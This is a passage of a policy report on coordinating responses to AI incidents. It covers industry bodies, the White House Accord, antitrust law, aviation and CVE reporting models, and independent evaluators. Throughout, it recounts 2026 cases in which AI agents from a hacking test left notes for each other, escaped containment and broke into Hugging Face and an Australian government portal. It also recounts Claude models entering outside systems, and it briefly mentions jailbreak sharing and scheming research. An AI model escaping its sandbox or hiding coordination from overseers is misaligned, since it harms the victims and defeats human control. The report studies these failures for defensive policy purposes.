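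Having several bodies also means more paperwork, and Vanuatu's few officials already struggle with the cyber directory and related mechanisms. The Harvard JOLT article argues that overlapping AI frameworks often produce confusion and inefficiency. Gaps are a more serious risk than duplication. A company with an incident to report may find that five bodies accept reports but none has a duty to warn the victim.

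The Carnegie argument still fits confidence-building measures better than the IAEA model does, because most of the measures do not require anyone to verify a rival's capabilities. Only the claims in system cards and shared evaluations come close to requiring this.

### The two proposed bodies compared

Neither body exists, so these entries are judgements about the proposals as of early December 2026.

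| Question | Inspectorate like the IAEA | Standards body like FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Would need testers nearly as skilled as the developers', fewer if it checked only chips and containment | Mostly legal and regulatory, with borrowed testers |
| Authority | High over states that sign, until a veto protects one | Indirect, through markets |
| Access | Potentially the deepest of any international body | Public laws, regulators and reports from computing providers |
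| Independence | Fair | Fair, lower if the United States and China can block decisions |
| Reach | Wide, but without the United States for now | Could start with middle powers |
| Confidentiality | The main obstacle for both leading countries | Good, since company secrets stay at home |
| Continuity | High once a treaty is in force | Good, since FATF has lasted from 1989 |

### Inspectors, standards and the 2026 break-ins

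An inspectorate that counted chips would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI in June 2026, because every chip would have matched its declaration. Inspectors who checked containment would have had a better chance of finding the problem, but only if someone had shown them what OpenAI's staff noticed in late May. The scientists' air gap would probably have done more than any inspection, because the agents would have had no network connection to exploit.

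The Chernobyl convention is the closest precedent for the Medicare break-in. A similar rule for AI would have obliged the United States to warn Australia immediately, but the American government would first have had to learn of the break-in. A standards body could have made that more likely by refusing to certify countries that did not require their developers to report. The GCSP article suggests a window of about 72 hours. Counted from OpenAI's own record of 12 August, that window would have required a report to Washington by 15 August, nearly four weeks before the company's email reached Services Australia.

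Under ICAO's aviation standards, the country where an aircraft crashes must promptly notify the countries of its registry, operator, designer and manufacturer. For AI, it would mainly have to be the developer's country that notifies the country where the agent did the damage, since the developer is often the only party that can identify the agent.

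## Developers coordinating themselves: the Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems, the company running it often holds the only logs that show where it came from. Its rivals may be running similar tests, and they employ people who can read the logs. The 2023 workshop's simplest version of incident sharing was a meeting between these companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has since turned the idea into a written agreement. In September 2026, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, making promises about their own controls and agreeing to meet regularly.

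### The Forum and its agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is legally a trade association, funded by industry, with a small staff under Chris Meserole, a former Brookings Institution researcher. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had put more than $10 million into research on AI security and evaluations. The Forum's members lobby for themselves, but Meserole testified that the Forum itself has a policy against lobbying.

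In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- Flaws: ways around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting without human direction.

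The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use it to strengthen its filters or write a safety test, but not to make its product more attractive. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. So far only the six members take part. The Forum wants to add other leading developers and is considering how to share information with governments.

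### Sharing, reporting and response

The same brief separates three activities that people often confuse. The examples in the last row come from the 2026 break-ins.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who to whom | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company to an authority | The affected company and whoever can help it |
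| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Example | Anthropic urging other developers to recheck their tests | OpenAI's notice to the European Commission | Hugging Face replacing stolen credentials |

The Forum worries most that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore wants regulators to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses to voluntary channels. It published this advice on 12 May 2026, the day OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other. Those notes were the kind of early warning the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing, but a company can only share a warning it recognises, and OpenAI's staff failed to recognise this one.

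The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. That suits developers better than victims, who need notice quickly, even if it is short and incomplete. The European Code of Practice meets both needs by calling for an early report followed by regular updates.

### What the Forum has to show for it

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and hacking requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. Neither this update nor the May brief gives the number of items shared, or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because another member had warned it. Confidentiality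 explains the lack of examples, but the Forum could publish totals without breaching it. The UN's disarmament office, for instance, publishes how many officials answered its test emails without identifying them.

One reported use had a commercial side. An unsigned business article, *Frontier Model Forum*, reports that the three most prominent members began a joint effort on 6 April 2026 against Chinese laboratories that were distilling their models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The sourcing is thin, but the account fits the Forum's other work. The Forum had published a brief on distillation in February, and Meserole told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a safety problem, but stopping it also protects the members' revenue. A channel that American companies use to watch Chinese ones may build trust among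 the American companies but reduce it between the two countries.

The Forum's most concrete recent product is a severity scale for jailbreaks that help hackers. The scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, combines four scores: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Security staff from several members helped write it. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Federal guidance on AI agents still lacks a common severity score, so the companies have produced one for jailbreaks before the government. However, the scale covers people who get past a model's safeguards, so it does not fit the case of OpenAI's agents, which had no outside attacker.

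There is no public sign that the Frontier Model Forum played any part in the Hugging Face incident. Its *Publications* page had nothing about the incident as of 10 September, and its 31 July brief dealt with AI agents and biological tools. Members may have talked privately, but the lesson that visibly passed between them did so through the press. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after learning what had happened at OpenAI. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other developers to run the same check.

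### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The risks include hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and companies should make sure that models do not enter other systems in unintended ways.
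2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

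The White House accord leaves out most of what a coordinator would do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could apply six different standards and all report success. The accord assigns nobody to call meetings or record their decisions. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts the views of two people close to the deal. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

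At the meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they would put the internal controls in place, according to CNA. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the same January dates. Each company still sets its own standards, and the signatories do not appear to have published a joint one.

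In practice, the White House task force has become the Accord's coordinator, since it called the meeting and announced the dates. Unless someone extends it, the task force's term ends less than two weeks after the last deadline.

### A standards body of their own

Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a more permanent body to set standards. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with others on the project. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. By late September it was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.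 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets its strength from its authority over its members. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. A voluntary AI body could write good standards, but a company that disliked them could leave.

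The three groups also have different members:

| Company | In the Forum | Signed the Accord | Planning the standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | not named |
| Amazon, Microsoft | yes | no | not named |
| Nvidia, xAI | no | yes | not named |

Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive were at the White House on the day but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia also leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group of dozens of companies formed to build open-source tools for cyber defence. The alliance formed in the week after OpenAI's disclosure. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it plans its own exchange for findings. Unless the two exchanges are connected,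 a warning sent to one will not reach everyone in the other.

### Why safety cooperation can look like collusion

Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to do less is suspect because it may cheat their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits of others against the harm. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss.

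Several safety measures resemble conduct that antitrust law forbids. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months of extra testing, customers would have fewer products to choose from. If they then refused to deal with a fourth company that skipped the tests, that company could call the refusal a boycott. Even a warning that a dangerous model is nearly ready gives competitors information about release plans.

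A safety purpose doesn't by itself exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them, and the carmakers settled. Official encouragement is also no defence. In a 1940 case about oil companies that bought up surplus petrol together, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government employees gave no immunity, so a signing ceremony with the president would not protect the Accord's signatories.

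On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the Accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks hard to prove. Rivals can reach the same opinion separately, so courts want facts that point to an actual agreement, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Even a weak lawsuit can make people cautious, because the lawyers defending it will tell engineers to write less to their counterparts at other companies.

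Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Whether companies need a waiver depends on the kind of safety work. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without one. A joint decision to slow down is much closer to an agreement to limit output. A company that wants to avoid that antitrust risk can only act alone, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it paused part of the training of its latest models.

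In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had asked Congress for something similar in June, including clarity on what export controls allow companies to share. Guidance is quicker to issue than a statute and easier to correct. It also avoids the main danger of an exemption, which is that companies allowed to discuss the pace of development in private could present a delay made for commercial reasons as a safety measure.

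Developers can build on some existing antitrust protections. A research venture or standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. The Justice Department can also say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, as it did in 2000 for electricity companies that wanted to share information on cyber threats. The 2015 cybersecurity law, if Congress renews it, also exempts exchanges of technical data about threats from antitrust law.

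Guidance binds only the agency that issues it, so the subscribers who sued in September could sue again. That risk is probably tolerable for sharing and standards, since courts weigh the benefits of such arrangements, but not for a collective pause. A government order requiring every developer to pause would be safer than a waiver, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not making an agreement with each other.

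### Common threats and private failures

Defenders of self-coordination can argue that it is faster. The Forum's agreement came into force in March 2025, before Europe's or California's reporting duty, and Anthropic needed nine days to recheck its tests and publish what it found. A regulator would first have had to learn what to ask for. The companies also employ the engineers that governments struggle to hire, and those engineers speak more freely when no one present can fine them.

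The best precedent for developers coordinating themselves is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and give the results privately to the chief executives. The utilities accepted this because another accident at any reactor could have shut down all the reactors. AI developers may now be in a similar position, since officials in California and Australia have proposed rules for the whole industry after failures mostly at one company.

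But the nuclear institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant, and insurers consider the institute's ratings when they set premiums. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without outside checks or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were cutting pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The Accord is currently more like the chemical programme, although outside auditors could change that.

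Critics see a conflict of interest that better design will not remove. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen responded to the Nvidia-led alliance by saying that the Hugging Face incident should "permanently put to rest the illusion" that voluntary industry schemes can replace government action. The Forum's record gives this some support. Its published results concern jailbreaks and outside attackers, which threaten every member equally, so a company loses little by warning the others, whereas a company that reports its own loss of control gives its rivals an advantage. *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, from Asianet Newsable, quotes Altman conceding in late September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents and explaining that staff were still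 working through enormous logs.

Another complaint is that the rules will favour the companies that write them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had the Accord's four layers, so signing required nothing new, while a later law on the same pattern would burden smaller developers and those that release open models most. It adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign in similar terms, and that the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others the day after the signing. The danger is real, but a law can avoid it by exempting small companies, as California's does from its heaviest duties. If the signatories already had all four layers, the Accord has probably changed little so far.

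The entries below are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, through members' own security and safety teams | High inside each company, with no shared staff |
| Authority | None | None, apart from pressure by the White House |
| Access | What members choose to send | Deep, but each auditor sees only one company |
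| Independence | Low, because the members pay for it | Low, better if auditors can publish |
| Reach | Six American companies | Six American companies, four of them in the Forum |
| Confidentiality | Good between members, no shield against a subpoena | No shared channel to protect |
| Continuity | Fair, running since 2023 | Weak once the task force's term ends |

### The 2026 break-ins

Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so it had no desk there to contact when it disclosed an unexplained intrusion on 16 July. If it had, the Forum's staff could have sent the details to six security teams that day and asked whether any of them was running a hacking test. OpenAI's own search took about a day once it began in earnest, so the answer might have come on 17 or 18 July instead of 20 July. The present agreement lets members use shared information to plan for incidents, but it doesn't provide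 for this kind of inquiry, and the Forum has not described any role for itself during an incident.

The Forum could have done more good earlier. If OpenAI had told the other members what its staff noticed in late May, Anthropic might have started its review in June. OpenAI didn't have to tell them, and the news would have reflected badly on its security.

The Accord might have helped inside OpenAI, because a team whose only job was to check the controls would have had more reason to question the June alert than on-call staff who were trying to keep a test running. But none of its four layers includes a duty to tell an organisation that a model has entered its systems, so OpenAI could have met every commitment and still warned Australia as late as it did.

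## Independent reporting centres: lessons from aviation, cybersecurity and AI incident databases

A developer that admits losing control of its agents gives its competitors an advantage, so companies are unlikely to tell the Frontier Model Forum much about their own failures. They are more likely to tell an outside organisation that sells no models and cannot punish anyone. Shoker and colleagues called for a reliable third party with enough staff to handle incoming reports and keep the database sound. American aviation has had such a body for fifty years, and in cybersecurity several bodies each do part of this work. AI has public databases, but their editors learn of most events from the press.

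### How aviation collects its mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

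The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes its view that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for the programme and asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

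NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends in a form. Airlines also forward reports from their own schemes.
2. Two analysts, most of them experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it.
3. If the report describes a present hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
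4. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
5. Staff return the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of submission. They delete their own copy of that information.
6. After a final check, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

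Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a lack of competence.

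The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. For 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated 126,000, of which airlines would forward about 85 percent. Processing them costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report, and nearly all of that is for labour. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, for which it expects only 4,000 reports a year, and the statement appears to give the same cost for each programme. If so, a railway report costs about $750. An AI centre's cost per report would probably be closer to the railway figure at first, since it would need skilled staff before it had many reports.

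NASA does not publish a headcount for the reporting system. In an older article, InvestigateWest put the team at about ten part-time experts, who reviewed every report but fully processed only a fifth of them. The system's director complained at the time that its funding had been flat since 1997.

NASA credits the reports with helping to develop the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and question one another. Most results are smaller. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and repaint an X marking a closed area. After another, the FAA corrected a chart that showed a holding pattern turning the wrong way. NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. The account of the larger achievements comes from NASA's own newsletter,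 where the agency concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What would not carry over to AI

Removing names works in aviation because a report of a confused approach to a busy airport could come from any of hundreds of crews. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a report that dozens of agents had escaped from a hacking test would point to one or two of them even without names. An AI reporting centre could publish the technique and withhold the circumstances, or hold a report back until several companies had reported something similar. Either choice would make the public record less useful.

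The waiver is also harder to copy. The FAA could promise not to impose its own penalties, which were the ones that mattered to most pilots. An AI developer has more to fear from state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, whom no federal agency can bind without a statute.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because doing so can save their licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose and would mainly worry about action by their employer, so the railway scheme fits them better. NASA says that agreements between rail companies and their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, protect people who report from action by their employer as well as from fines. If AI developers signed similar agreements, an engineer could describe a near miss without first persuading a manager that it was worth reporting.

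### The catalogue that nearly stopped

An independent centre still depends on its funder. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, founded in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that companies and governments know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the programme under a contract with the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

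In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire with no renewal in place. A lapse would have stopped new entries and eventually closed the programme's website. CISA used a contract option to extend it on the evening before it ran out. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025), the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran to 16 March 2026. Speaking for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman blamed "a contract administration issue" and denied any shortage of money. That is only partly reassuring, because it means a paperwork delay was enough to alarm security teams around the world.

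Several members of the programme's board responded by announcing a non-profit CVE Foundation, which they had spent a year planning, to take over the catalogue from its single government sponsor. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that MITRE and CISA then renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The foundation began to reconsider its plans. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly, and in spring 2026 a board member from Intel still described funding as a large problem, according to IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026).

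Congress has not settled the matter either. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) describes a proposal to write the programme into law under a 15-member board with seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. The House Rules Committee kept the proposal from a vote in July. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees the programme at CISA, welcomed the idea of a statute but warned against fixing too many details in it. She cited a pilot that lets selected AI companies number the flaws their own models discover, which may require some programme leaders to have AI expertise.

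The programme's structure may be a better model for AI than its funding. More than 530 software makers, research groups and national agencies share the intake with MITRE by assigning numbers within their own areas, and larger bodies supervise groups of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became one of these supervisors in November 2025 and wants to reach the same level as CISA and MITRE. An AI centre could likewise let each developer log minor events in a common format and keep its own staff for serious cases.

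Sharing out the work has not solved the quality problem. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, and a forecast of about 96,000 new entries for 2026. AI finds more flaws but also produces more plausible-sounding reports that someone has to check. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), a co-founder of one numbering organisation says some flaws get a number almost at once while others wait weeks or months. CISA now puts improving the quality of records ahead of adding more.

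### Emergency response teams

The workshop used computer emergency response teams, which help people during an incident rather than just cataloguing problems, as an analogy for an AI incident body. In November 1988 a self-copying program known as the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, and administrators had no common place to call. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had Carnegie Mellon University set up the first such team as a coordination centre. Many countries later created national teams, and in 1990 a group of teams formed an international forum so that they would know one another before the next emergency. A team takes a victim's call, works out what is happening, finds the maker of the faulty software and warns others who use it. From 2000 the Carnegie Mellon centre's policy was to publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the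 maker had fixed it. Such a deadline gives a body without legal powers some influence over a company that would like to wait.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains it. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors review the entries, which are based on publicly available sources (Our World in Data, 2026). The database separates incidents from reports, which are usually news articles, and an incident has about four reports on average. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's director, gives the total number of reports as of May.

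Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents to the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups them by theme. Of these, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 political influence, and only 11 the misuse or misbehaviour of AI agents and hacking tools. He warns against reading these counts as measures of how often harm occurs. He spent part of the spring searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases the database had missed, and one cluster came from Kosovo because he worked backwards through its local press.

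The AI Incident Database (AIID) is also short of money. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 as traffic outgrew the free service. He is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI compliance services, and offers them early access to data and a say in the database's development. Those companies have an interest in making AI look risky enough to need their products. This conflict of interest is milder than if AI developers funded the database, but an incident database should still disclose what its sponsors request.

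The communications consultant Charlie Pownall started a second collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), in 2019. It also includes disputes where nobody has shown any harm. Shoker and colleagues found in April 2023 that most entries in the two collections came from journalists' investigations. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 used AIAAIC data to report a 26-fold rise in incidents between 2012 and 2021. Some of that rise must reflect growing press interest in AI.

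The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of editors. It gathers news articles from a commercial feed, and an AI system classifies each event as an incident if it has caused harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. The monitor listed about 18,935 events on 10 November 2026, up from about 16,358 in mid-July. At that pace it adds nearly 8,000 a year. The AI Incident Database added 365 in the nine months to July, a rate of fewer than 500 a year.

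The difference comes mostly from what each one counts. The monitor's entries for early November include Norway's limits on new data centres, which the software labelled a hazard because of possible electricity shortages, and job cuts at the airline Qantas, which it labelled an incident. An official who wants to know how often AI agents escape would have to discard nearly all of these entries. The monitor is better at showing broad trends. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, found that the number of reported incidents is growing but their share of all AI-related events has stayed stable.

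Incident collections based on press reports often lack technical detail. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually cannot see the logs or test settings, or learn whether the developer already knew. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues conclude from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable, and suggest that editors record it openly. Press-based collections also rarely include near misses, because there is no harm for newspapers to report.

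### Proposals for a confidential AI centre

Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, suggested three ideas. The first was a compulsory repository under federal oversight, holding first-hand reports that officials could investigate. The second was a channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear. The third was a database of AI systems, started before any incident occurs, to help detect early warning signs. One office would struggle to run both the repository and the confidential channel, because investigators need the names that the channel would remove. Aviation separates these two jobs. NASA's reporting system excludes accidents, which a separate federal board investigates.

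*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as dependent on a scheme's purpose. For learning from near misses, NASA's record supports choosing a non-regulator.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed something narrower, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, power companies and other industries have run such centres since the late 1990s to share warnings about attacks. The AI version would pass threat information to operators of critical infrastructure, so it would be more useful to a hospital facing AI-assisted hackers than to a developer whose own AI agents had escaped.

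### How many people intake takes

The workshop did not define "sufficient staff", and there is no published figure for how many hours an AI incident report takes to handle. The estimate below therefore assumes 5,000 reports a year, about ten times the rate at which the AI Incident Database adds incidents, because near misses should far outnumber published harms. It also assumes that screening a report takes one hour, that one report in ten needs 20 hours of analysis, and that a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training.

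| Task | Calculation | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5,000 reports × 1 hour | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Full analysis | 500 reports × 20 hours | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| One duty officer at all times | 24 hours × 365 days | 8,760 | 5.5 |
| Total | | 23,760 | 14.9 |

Five more people for law, security and management would bring the centre's staff to about 20. At $250,000 each, 20 people would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISI's budget.

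The result depends most on what companies send. If they forwarded 50,000 automated alerts, screening alone would need 31 people. NASA handles more reports than that by spending little time on most of them. If its analysts cost $150,000 a year each, its labour budget pays for about 14 minutes of work per report. Reading an account of an agent's behaviour over several days would take longer.

Software could do some of the screening, and members of the public have suggested that NASA use language models for it. But a centre that used a commercial model to screen AI incident reports might send a confidential report to the company the report is about. A model running on the centre's own computers would avoid this problem.

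### The seven questions

The confidential centre in this table is hypothetical. It has the staff described above and a statute that protects reports.

| Question | Confidential AI centre | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good, if it can hire testers | Strong on classification, not on testing | Automated |
| Authority | None | None | None |
| Access | First-hand accounts from engineers | Public sources | News articles |
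| Independence | Good, but exposed to its funder | Good, with some risk from sponsors | Good |
| Reach | One country at first | Worldwide, uneven by language | Worldwide |
| Confidentiality | High | None, by design | None, by design |
| Continuity | Depends on a protected budget | Fair, with tight funds | Good while the OECD pays |

### The 2026 break-ins

If a confidential reporting centre had existed in late May 2026, any member of the OpenAI team that saw agents leaving notes for each other could have written to it. Two screeners would have read the report within a week, and an alert could have reached every developer by early June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. But an engineer would first have had to find the notes strange enough to report. Pilots report even trivial events partly because filing the form protects them, and the centre would have to give engineers a comparable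 reason.

The same procedures would have been too slow in July. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on Thursday 16 July, and a period of five working days from then would have ended on 23 July, two days after OpenAI explained the intrusion. A duty officer working as emergency response teams do could have telephoned the developers on the afternoon of the disclosure.

Such an officer could have called Australia's national response team about the Medicare portal in August, if OpenAI had reported the break-in when its security team recorded it. The public databases could not list it until the prime minister spoke about it in September. Officials in Canberra could have closed the hole knowing only which system the agent had entered and how, but they would have asked whose agent it was, and answering would have conflicted with the centre's promise of secrecy. The centre would need a rule, agreed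 with developers beforehand, that it may tell victims the company's name even when it may not tell the public.

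## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

A reporting centre receives only the information engineers choose to give it, so it cannot check a developer's claim that a new model is safe. Three of the 2023 measures (system cards, shared evaluations and collaborative red teaming) depend on such checks. Government institutes do some of this testing, as do research groups outside government. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these research groups work inside their companies.

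### Checking a developer's claims

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. A foreign official reading only Anthropic's report could easily have missed these weaknesses.

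Apollo Research, a London group, looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. Its findings often appear in the developers' own system cards, and its *Scheming research* page includes a model it declined to assess formally. Such a refusal is useful to readers of a system card if the developer reports it there.

Rival companies can do some of this checking for each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. The tests covered only public models. Neither company is likely to give its main competitor access to an unreleased model, but either might give access to a group that doesn't sell models.

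OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that developers usually brought evaluators in shortly before a release. That is too late to observe training or internal use, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

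### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

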